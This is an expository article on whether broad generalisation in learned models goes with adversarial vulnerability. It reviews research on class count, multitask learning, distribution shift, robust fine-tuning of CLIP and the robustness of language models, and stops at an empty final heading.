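# Generalisation breadth and adversarial vulnerability in learned models

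## What broad generalisation and adversarial vulnerability mean

Generalisation is a model's ability to perform well on inputs absent from its training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would judge it the same as before. Image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a set of classes, often generalise well but fail on adversarial examples. A network that correctly labels most of the photographs in a new test set may mislabel nearly all of them after pixel changes too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and asked how a network could generalise so well and still be confused by them.

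Some explanations of adversarial vulnerability attribute it partly to generalisation breadth, the range of inputs, classes, tasks or conditions that a model must handle. Testing this idea requires careful definitions, because researchers use "breadth" in at least five senses and measure vulnerability in several ways.

### Senses of breadth

In its narrowest sense, generalisation means accuracy on fresh data from the same source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10, which holds tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which holds larger photographs in a thousand. Existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet ones. The ranking of the models barely changed, and on CIFAR-10 each extra point on the old test went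 with about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning against the old test sets.

A model can also be broader by distinguishing more classes (CIFAR-100 has a hundred) or by performing more tasks, such as reading street numbers as well as recognising animals. The distinction between a task and a dataset is not always clear. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) points out that a dataset of street-number photographs clearly measures transcription, but that it is hard to name the real-world task CIFAR-10 measures.

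Changed conditions are another kind of test, in which the classes stay the same but the circumstances of the picture vary. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, including noise, blur, snow and compression, each at five levels of severity. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic changes with natural ones, meaning unmodified photographs from a different collection. Across 204 ImageNet models, robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Calling a model robust therefore means little without specifying what it is robust to.

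Zero-shot classification is the widest sense, and it too has two meanings. In computer vision it usually means recognising classes that never appeared in training. The 2021 paper that introduced CLIP extended the term to whole datasets that the model had not trained on. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. One part of it turns an image into a vector and another turns text into a vector. To classify a picture, a user supplies a phrase for each candidate class ("a photo of a dog"), and CLIP selects the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. Adding a class requires only one more phrase. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images, though it did poorly at counting objects and classifying satellite photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the training data for large language models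 are so vast that nobody can be certain a supposedly new task was missing from them.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, let y be its correct class, and let δ be a list of changes, one for each number. x + δ is an adversarial example if the model assigns it a class other than y and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) also require that the model classify the unchanged image x correctly.

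"Size" needs a norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up to compare defences, uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. (A digital image usually stores each colour value at one of 256 levels, hence the 255.)

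These budgets permit quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. An attacker can change every value by about 3% of its range under the L-infinity budget. Under the L2 budget, the attacker can change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 by about 0.9% of their range. Robust accuracies under different norms are therefore not comparable.

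The budget is a crude stand-in for human judgement. Croce and colleagues chose thresholds within which the true class should stay the same, though they describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A rotation or a shift in colour can far exceed the budget and still leave the class obvious to a person.

### How an attack searches

Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the results, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. When an optimiser chose the changes to fool a particular network, changes roughly a sixteenth as large made it misclassify every image.

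The usual guide for the search is the input gradient. This is the list of derivatives of the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to each input value, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, follows that direction in short steps:

δ(t+1) = P[ δ(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x + δ(t), y) ) ]

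Here L is the loss, ∇ₓ L is the input gradient, and α is the step size. Each step computes the gradient at the current image and uses the sign of each entry to move the corresponding pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, so the attack performs gradient ascent despite its name. The projection P then brings δ back inside the budget, which for the L-infinity norm means clipping each entry of δ to between −ε and ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of this kind, of size ε, from the original image.

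Finding an adversarial example takes few steps when the network has no defence. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an ordinary ImageNet network at a perturbation budget of 4/255. A defended network still classifies some images correctly after thousands of steps.

### Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, and Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers estimate it by running the strongest attack they have and counting the inputs on which it fails.

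Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty.

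Two practices reduce the error. RobustBench runs four different attacks in turn, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack by altering the defence so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then checking whether the attack finds them. If it cannot, its failure against the original defence is not evidence of robustness. Certified methods prove a lower bound on robustness, but the bound is often far below the true value.

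In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 defended image classifiers from RobustBench, all published by 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. This 18-point gap measures how vulnerable the model still is. Measuring how much standard accuracy is lost to the defence instead requires a comparison with undefended models, the best of which reach 99.5%. Defended CIFAR-10 models had standard accuracy 7.6 points lower on average than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and 7.9 points lower where Bunzel could match the design exactly.

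### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with its loss after the worst change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Each round perturbs a batch of examples with projected gradient descent, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples.

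The result depends on how good the inner search is. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at a large budget, the networks fitted the narrow set of changes that attack produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. To check that projected gradient descent was searching well, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient-based methods will not find points with much higher loss, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated ones could exist.

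Training on random noise is also no substitute for training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random changes of the full permitted size, and it still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the error from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the error would presumably have been higher under a stronger attack.

For a model like CLIP, researchers also measure how broadly robustness generalises. They adversarially fine-tune the model on one dataset, such as ImageNet, and then attack it on datasets not used in the tuning. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) calls performance on this test zero-shot robustness. Without adversarial fine-tuning, imperceptible changes to an image can alter CLIP's prediction.

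### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs no deep network at all. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one class if the total score is above a threshold and the other class if it is below. Give it the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and weights that all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Now raise every input with a positive weight by 8/255 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change shifts the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01, about 0.0003. But all the shifts have the same sign, so together they come to

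(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

In general, the shift is the budget times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so it does not grow with the number of inputs if the weights shrink in proportion. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.017, which is 55 times less, so random noise is a weak attack. Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the class depends on how far the score was from the threshold.

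The effect occurs in trained models. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and a one-step attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%. They argued that deep networks fail in the same way because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. The success of a one-step attack on deep networks supports this argument, but the linear account is incomplete. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, twenty steps found many errors that one step had missed, which would not happen if the loss were linear for all perturbations within the budget.

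The formula has no term for classes, tasks or conditions. A classifier of 3s and 7s is about as narrow as a classifier can be, and it fails almost completely. If breadth matters on this account, it must affect the weights, either by making them larger or by leaving the scores closer to the threshold.

The Lipschitz constant measures the same kind of sensitivity for any model. It is the smallest number K such that the output never moves by more than K times the distance the input moves. A small enough K guarantees that no adversarial example exists within the budget, but a large upper bound on K does not show that one exists. Szegedy and colleagues bounded eight layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, one at a time. The product of these bounds is roughly 790,000, which is far too loose to rule out adversarial examples.

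The input gradient can also help explain a model's output. An attribution map scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output, and one simple kind shows the size of the input gradient at every pixel.

### The strong and weak forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that any model that performs well over a wide enough range must have adversarial examples within a small budget, whatever its design, data or training. The weak form is that current training tends to produce breadth and vulnerability together, so a different method might produce breadth without vulnerability.

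A single system that generalises broadly and is robust would refute the strong form. Human vision is the obvious candidate, and Hendrycks and Dietterich say small changes to an image do not fool it. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody can compute an input gradient for a person, so nobody has tested human vision with the attack used on networks. Narrow models that are vulnerable, like the classifier of 3s and 7s, do not refute the strong form, since vulnerability may have several causes, but they leave less vulnerability for breadth to explain.

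Goodfellow and colleagues give the most direct argument for the weak form. A large enough network can represent functions that resist adversarial changes, but the ordinary training objective contains no term that favours them. This leaves open whether training with any feasible amount of data and computation would produce such a function that is also accurate over a broad range, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

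The claim took shape between 2013 and 2019. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others, even those trained on entirely separate data, so a quirk of one model was an unlikely cause. They guessed that the examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the examples to linearity instead. They also described a tension, though theirs was between resisting attack and being easy to train. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported a suspicion in the field that the weakness was inherent in deep learning, but their own results gave some reason to doubt it.

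*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the change needed to fool a model shrank with the logarithm of its error, so more accurate models tended to be easier to fool. This is a correlation across a few designs, and accuracy on a single dataset is the only measure of breadth. A network's design also mattered more than its size. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in one simple setting. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attributed much of the vulnerability to the data rather than the models, because the data contain features that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

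## What happens when a model must cover more classes, tasks and conditions

The 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet models could not isolate the effect of breadth, because the models differed in design as well as accuracy. A more direct test is to broaden what a model must cover in one respect, keep everything else as similar as possible, and measure robustness again. Researchers have done this for classes and for tasks, and found opposite effects on robustness.

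### More classes

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) trained networks on subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (digits from street-number photographs) and CIFAR-10, forming each subset by adding classes to the previous one. Robustness declined on all three datasets as the number of classes grew, with some random variation. They attribute the decline to the more complicated boundary needed to separate more classes, which makes the classifier easier to attack.

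Part of such a decline is simple arithmetic. Let s_k(x) be the score that a classifier gives to class k for an image x whose correct class is y. The classifier is right when the margin

m(x) = s_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of s_k(x)

is positive, and it is robust at x when the margin stays positive for every change within the budget. Now add a class and leave the other scores alone. The maximum runs over one more rival, so the margin can shrink but never grow. Standard and robust accuracy on the old images can therefore only fall or stay the same. Retraining a network changes its scores, so this proves nothing about the experiments. It does mean that a falling curve, taken alone, is weak evidence that breadth does anything special to adversarial robustness.

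Sun and colleagues scored each network only on test images that it classified correctly before the attack. This removed some of the effect of task difficulty, because images that the harder task had already caused the network to misclassify did not count. But a harder task would also leave the network classifying other images correctly by thinner margins, and those images did count. The networks with more classes also had more training data, because each new class added its own images. The amount of data could have affected the class results too, since Sun and colleagues found in a separate experiment that the robustness of ordinarily trained networks first fell and then rose as the training set grew.

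In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) controlled for the amount of training data. They trained nine digit classifiers, the narrowest on 0 and 1 and the broadest on all ten digits. In one version they used every available image, so the total grew with each added digit. In the other they fixed the total at 10,000 images, divided evenly among the classes. They chose MNIST because a classifier can reach similar standard accuracy on two digits and on ten, which most datasets do not allow. Robustness declined as the number of digits increased in both versions, and also with two unusual designs for the network's final layers.

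Fixing the total number of training images gives the two-digit classifier 5,000 examples of each digit and the ten-digit classifier only 1,000. But the version that used every image kept the number per digit roughly constant. Since both versions show the same decline, the amount of data is an unlikely explanation.

Other explanations remain possible. Li and colleagues used only the one-step attack, a weak one they chose deliberately because a strong attack might have wiped out the differences between classifiers. They also added the digits in numerical order, so the classes became more similar as their number grew. The first pair, 0 and 1, is among the easiest to tell apart, while the last digit added, 9, looks a good deal like 4 and 7.

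A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that similarity matters a lot. They kept the number of classes at 11, with 1,000 training images in each, and trained the same kind of network on three sets of classes:

- photo-editing styles, where the same picture appears in every class with a different filter
- ordinary ImageNet objects
- brightness bands, where each image is random noise whose pixel values all fall within one narrow range.

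Li and colleagues picked the ImageNet classes so that standard accuracy would be close to that on the styles. Robustness still differed, and it increased with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. It was highest for the brightness bands and lowest for the styles. When they made the bands overlap, robustness fell.

So models can differ greatly in robustness without differing in their number of classes, and equal standard accuracy does not guarantee equal robustness. Adding classes probably matters mainly because it tends to crowd them together. Researchers can test this more cleanly by varying the number of classes while keeping the number of internal dimensions fixed. These experiments cannot show how much of the original decline comes from crowding and how much comes simply from having more wrong classes to choose from. A model with only two classes can also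 fail severely, as the classifier of 3s and 7s did.

Sun and colleagues suggest combining several models that each handle a simple task. It is not obvious that this helps, because the combined system must still select which model's output to use for a given image, and that selection has to work across the full range of classes.

### More tasks

Adding tasks seems to have the opposite effect. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied models in which one shared network extracts features from an image and a separate small network for each task turns those features into an output. One task might be to label every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to (semantic segmentation), and another to estimate how far away each surface is. Training minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses.

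Their theoretical argument concerns an attacker who wants to spoil all M tasks at once. Let r_c be the input gradient of the loss for task c. If the tasks have equal weight, the attacker must follow the average gradient:

R = (1/M) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M)

For a small L2 budget, the damage is proportional to the length of R. Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, and the expected squared length of R is then σ²/M, where σ² is the expected squared length of one task's gradient. Vulnerability therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Four unrelated tasks halve it, and nine cut it to a third. Related tasks cancel less, and the general formula is

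vulnerability ∝ √( [ 1 + (2/M) · Σ over i > j of Cov(r_i, r_j) / Cov(r_i, r_i) ] / M ).

As a check, suppose all the tasks have the same gradient. Every ratio in the sum is then 1, and there are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the whole expression equals 1 for any number of tasks, which means that repeating the same task gives no protection.

The argument assumes that the gradients average to zero and that the budget is tiny, but its main limitation is that it covers only attackers who try to fool every task at once, which is harder than fooling one. An attacker who only wants to corrupt the depth estimate can follow the depth gradient alone, and the theorem does not imply that this gradient is any smaller.

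Mao and colleagues therefore also tested attacks on single tasks. They trained 11 single-task models and 110 two-task models on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, pairing each of 11 main tasks with each of the ten others. They attacked only the main task, using 50 steps of projected gradient descent and an L-infinity budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Adding the second task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 cases, by an average of 10.23%. It improved performance on unaltered images in 70 cases, by an average of 4.7%.

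The effect of adding a second task varied widely between task pairs. Learning segmentation as well made one kind of depth estimator 59% better under attack, while learning to predict shading made another kind 17% worse. The improvement was also small compared with the damage attacks do. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, segmentation was scored out of 100 by the overlap between predicted and true regions. A single-task network's score fell from 48.58 on unaltered images to 10.15 after 100 attack steps, and adding a second task raised the attacked score by about one point. When Mao and colleagues combined multitask learning with adversarial training, the score was 2.40 points higher than with adversarial training on segmentation alone.

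Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, disputed the general claim that training on more tasks makes a model more robust. They found that adding auxiliary tasks blindly, or merely adjusting the task weights, "provides a false sense of robustness", and that the choice of task was an important factor. This does not flatly contradict the earlier results, since 20 of the 110 pairs had failed to improve. The disagreement is over whether the improvement comes from the number of tasks, in which case almost any extra task should help, or from the particular task added. If the particular task is the cause, "train on more tasks" is poor advice and the title of the 2020 paper overstates its finding.

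Later work fits the second reading better. *GAT* (2023) combines adversarial training with carefully selected and balanced auxiliary tasks. On CheXpert, a medical imaging dataset, this raised AUC under attack from 50% to 83%. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 56.21% robust accuracy and beat eight other kinds of adversarial training. These effects are much larger than those of multitask learning alone, but they depend on adversarial training and a good choice of task, so they are weak evidence about the effect of breadth itself.

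A new class competes with the old ones for the same output, so it adds a way to be wrong, whereas a new task has its own output and adds no wrong answers to the old task. The new task also gives the shared features another use, which may rule out some fragile solutions. This explanation of why classes and tasks behave so differently is a guess, but the difference alone is a problem for any theory in which every kind of breadth raises vulnerability.

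### Changed conditions

For changed conditions, the best evidence comes from studies of the reverse relationship, in which researchers take models hardened against attack and test how well they cope when backgrounds and viewpoints change.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes core features, which determine the correct answer, from spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. If the task is to identify waterbirds, a bird's shape is a core feature and the lake behind it is a spurious one. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can steer a model away from core features, though one might expect the opposite.

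Their analysis uses linear regression, in which a model with weights θ predicts a number Y from inputs X. For a budget ε in the L_p norm, the worst squared error that an attacker can cause is

( |Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε · ‖θ‖_q )², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second is a penalty on the size of the weights, measured in the dual of the attack's norm. For an L2 attack, the dual is also the L2 norm. For an L1 attack, which limits the total size of the changes, the penalty is the size of the largest weight. For an L-infinity attack, it is the sum of the weights' sizes.

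An extreme case shows why the norm matters. Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each, and its predictions will be identical. Putting all the weight on the core feature gives a penalty of ε in every norm. Splitting the weight reduces the penalty to 0.5ε under an L1 attack and 0.71ε under an L2 attack, so adversarial training favours the split. Under an L-infinity attack, the penalty is ε either way, so adversarial training does not favour the split.

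In the L-infinity case, the scale of the features also matters. If the spurious feature takes values three times as large as the core feature, a weight of one third on the spurious feature alone gives the same prediction at a third of the penalty. The model benefits from using the feature with larger values because an attacker limited to small changes can't easily disturb it.

Real spurious features are imperfect copies, and in that case the trade-off depends on the attack budget. Moayeri and colleagues simulated a model with two core and three spurious features. Under L1 and L2 attacks, the model shifted more weight to the spurious features as the budget grew. Under L-infinity attacks, it did so only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they disrupted the spurious correlations, the model that used every feature did worse than one restricted to core features.

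Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 ImageNet networks, ten adversarially trained with L2 budgets and ten with L-infinity budgets. Such networks have lower standard accuracy, so they compared each network's accuracy on other datasets as a share of its ImageNet accuracy. On the corrupted images of Hendrycks and Dietterich, this share was roughly constant across all the networks, whether or not they were adversarially trained. On ObjectNet, it was smaller for the adversarially trained networks. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It changes the usual background, while blur and noise leave it in place, and Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks rely more on spurious features. But an unusual angle also changes how the object itself looks, so the ObjectNet results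 alone cannot show that backgrounds are the cause.

Moayeri and colleagues also ran two more specific tests with pasted backgrounds. The first used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, and compared accuracy on objects pasted over backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted over random backgrounds. Nine of the ten L2 networks had a larger drop than undefended networks, but only five of the ten L-infinity networks did. One L2 network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while its undefended counterpart lost 9.7%. The second test used Waterbirds, in which a model must separate landbirds from waterbirds after training on images where 95% of the birds have a matching background. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network. Mismatched backgrounds then reduced accuracy more for all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks than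 for undefended ones.

The L2 result is convincing. For L-infinity training, the more common setting on leaderboards, these two tests show no clear effect, since five or six out of ten is about what chance would produce.

Spurious features can raise robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the colour partly predicted the class. Ordinarily trained networks did better under attack as the link between colour and class grew stronger, provided the test images kept the tint. A benchmark can therefore overstate how well a hardened model will do elsewhere if its test images share the shortcuts of the training images.

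Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked more closely at the L-infinity case. Their model has one core and one spurious feature. The quantities that matter are how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training, and separability, which is the distance between the two classes along a feature relative to the spread within each class. They trained a linear classifier, perturbed the training data to attack it, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and tested the second classifier on data where the spurious feature carried no information.

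When the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, training on perturbed data made performance worse under both the L-infinity and L2 norms. L-infinity perturbations improved performance over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, and also when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. L2 perturbations gave no consistent benefit. Standard adversarial training, which renews the perturbations at every step, produced the same pattern.

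So hardening a model does not always make it depend on shortcuts. However, Wang and colleagues used synthetic data and a small budget, and they say that separability is hard to measure in real images. It is therefore unclear whether hardening a model on a dataset like ImageNet would make it depend on shortcuts.

### Zero-shot classification

CLIP gives the starkest example of a hardened model losing range, and the way it classifies helps to explain why. Write f(x) for the picture's vector, from the image encoder, and g(t_k) for the vector of the phrase for class k, from the text encoder. CLIP's preference for the closest phrase then becomes a probability for each class:

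p(k | x) = exp( cos(f(x), g(t_k)) / τ ) / Σ_j exp( cos(f(x), g(t_j)) / τ ).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the sum runs over all the candidate phrases, and τ is a small constant that turns modest differences in angle into confident predictions. An attacker changes the pixels until f(x) is closer to another phrase's vector, while the phrase vectors stay fixed. Each phrase a user adds takes some of the input space from the others, and the same image encoder must work for any list of phrases.

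Undefended CLIP has almost no resistance to adversarial attack. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average robust accuracy of 0.05% across 14 datasets at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers also fail within a few attack steps, so this result is not good evidence that breadth makes models more vulnerable.

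The standard remedy is to fine-tune the image encoder on adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures while leaving the text encoder unchanged. According to a survey by Xu and Sun (2025), *Navigating the Trade-off*, the simplest version, standard adversarial training, improved CLIP's robustness on ImageNet but almost completely destroyed its ability to classify images from 15 other datasets. TeCoA, a method from December 2022, trains the encoder to place each attacked image closer to the phrase for its correct class than to the phrases for other classes. In the original experiments, this raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

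TeCoA still greatly reduces standard accuracy, but not on ImageNet, the dataset used for tuning. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, compared CLIP before and after TeCoA on 15 datasets. Standard accuracy rose from 59.53% to 63.50% on ImageNet, but fell from 83.61% to 56.24% on photographs of food, from 54.10% to 33.88% on car models, and from 45.40% to 27.22% on satellite images. The encoder seems to have specialised in ImageNet, since general damage to its vision should have lowered accuracy there too.

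Several causes probably contribute:

- Any fine-tuning, even on unaltered images, can erode what CLIP learned from its original 400 million pairs of images and captions, as Xing and colleagues point out. Some of the loss therefore has nothing to do with attacks.
- ImageNet labels treat every wrong class as equally wrong. The original CLIP places a picture of a wolf fairly close to the phrase for a husky, and such gradations help it to recognise classes that ImageNet lacks. Training on a single correct label ignores them.
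- ImageNet fine-tuning pulls all the pictures in a class towards one phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", whereas the original captions differed from picture to picture.

Two methods from 2026 address these causes. AGFT, by Cui and colleagues, still uses ImageNet pictures but replaces the single correct label with the original CLIP's probabilities for all the phrases. It softens those probabilities because the original model's confidence may not suit a model under attack. AdvFLYP, by Xing and colleagues, replaces ImageNet with a million image–caption pairs from the web. It uses CLIP's original training objective, which rewards matching each image in a batch to its own caption rather than to those of the other images. The full version also penalises changing the image vectors or the predictions too much.

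The table gives average accuracy in per cent. All attacks have an L-infinity budget of 1/255. AutoAttack is the four-attack test that RobustBench uses. PMG-AFT is a variant of TeCoA that penalises departures from the original CLIP's predictions. FARE trains the encoder without labels to keep an attacked image's vector near its original position.

| Model | Standard accuracy, 15 datasets (Cui and colleagues) | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Standard accuracy, 14 datasets (Xing and colleagues) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
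|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.20 | 6.24 | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| TeCoA | 56.93 | 38.51 | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.23 | 41.66 | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| FARE | – | – | 59.45 | 20.97 |
| AGFT | 61.35 | 46.57 | – | – |
| AdvFLYP, full version | – | – | 55.84 | 37.74 |

AGFT recovers about half of the standard accuracy that TeCoA loses, and AdvFLYP about two fifths. Both also improve on TeCoA's robust accuracy, which would be impossible if standard and robust accuracy traded off at a fixed rate, so at least part of TeCoA's loss was avoidable. Cui and colleagues' averages include ImageNet, on which they tuned the models, but excluding it makes little difference. Standard accuracy is then 66.7% for CLIP, 56.5% for TeCoA and 61.4% for AGFT.

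By contrast, FARE keeps most of CLIP's standard accuracy but gains much less robustness. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, likewise found that it preserved accuracy on other datasets much better than TeCoA did.

Xing and colleagues also tested whether the data or the objective matters more. Using CLIP's original objective on ImageNet with fixed phrases was no better than earlier methods. Writing a separate caption for each ImageNet picture, with the help of another model, improved robustness, though less than web data did. Varied text therefore seems to matter, and varied pictures probably do too. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tuned all the competing methods on the same image–caption dataset, CC3M. TeCoA had lower standard accuracy than AGFT and AdvFLYP on every measure listed, so replacing ImageNet does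 not fix this weakness. The paper's new method beat both AGFT and AdvFLYP on all but one of those measures, which suggests that more accuracy can be recovered.

The averages hide some failures. On satellite images, both AGFT and AdvFLYP had lower standard accuracy than TeCoA. On ObjectNet, Xing and colleagues found that the original CLIP scored 33.28%, PMG-AFT 21.47% and AdvFLYP 22.36%, even though PMG-AFT had improved slightly on ImageNet, from 59.75% to 61.74%. Moayeri and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary classifiers. Training on a million varied web images barely changed it.

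The robust accuracies also depend on the attack used. TGA-ZSR, another method for tuning CLIP, scored 37.93% against a ten-step attack in the tests by Xing and colleagues, but 0.07% against AutoAttack. The AGFT figure in the table comes from a 20-step attack of the weaker kind, so it could be too high. These models are robust only to very small changes. At 4/255, the full version of AdvFLYP kept 3.98% accuracy against AutoAttack and TeCoA kept 2.49%, though the training had used only 1/255.

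Robustness can also fail to carry over to new classes. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and replaces prompt words such as "a photo of a" with vectors learned from attacked images. They trained the prompts on some classes of an object dataset and tested them on others. As training continued, the loss under attack stayed stable for the training classes but rose for the new ones. The gap between attacked and unattacked loss also widened, so the prompts were losing robustness on new classes, not just general accuracy.

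Chen and colleagues blame shortcuts, which they illustrate with a two-feature example. The training classes lie 3 units apart along a meaningful feature and 6 units apart along a shortcut. Adversarial prompt tuning relies on the shortcut because a small change is less likely to bridge the larger gap. When the shortcut is reversed in the new classes, robust accuracy falls to 0%. This closely resembles Moayeri and colleagues' finding that L-infinity training increases reliance on spurious features when those features have the larger scale. Chen and colleagues propose training decoy prompts to capture the shortcuts and forcing the real prompt to point in a different direction. They report that this substantially improves robustness on new classes.

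### Larger language models

Language models cover a wider range of tasks than any image classifier, but experimenters usually vary the models' size rather than their range of tasks. Size is a poor proxy for breadth because larger models tend to do more tasks well and also do each task better.

*FLUKE* (2025) tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on mathematical word problems after small edits to the wording. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, its measure of unrobustness (lower is better) fell from 10% to 2% for spelling changes, but only from 22% to 17% for edits involving negation. Going up to 405 billion parameters did not help further. *FLUKE* describes this as diminishing returns, but the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one on seven of the eleven kinds of edit. These differences are a few points, so they may well be noise.

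*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) varied how the same text was split into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model receives as input. On mathematical problems in several languages, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 44 and 45 with the usual tokens. When the text was split randomly, the drop in score was 21.09% for the smallest model and 16.21% for the largest. Robustness improved while ordinary performance barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two must trade off. Most of the overall benefit came from the increase from 4 to 8 billion parameters.

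The two tests show that larger models often cope better with unusual input, which is robustness to changed conditions. Neither test involves an adversary searching for the worst possible change. Unoptimised edits, like random noise on images, are a weak attack, so these results do not establish that larger language models are harder to attack.

### Widening a model and hardening it

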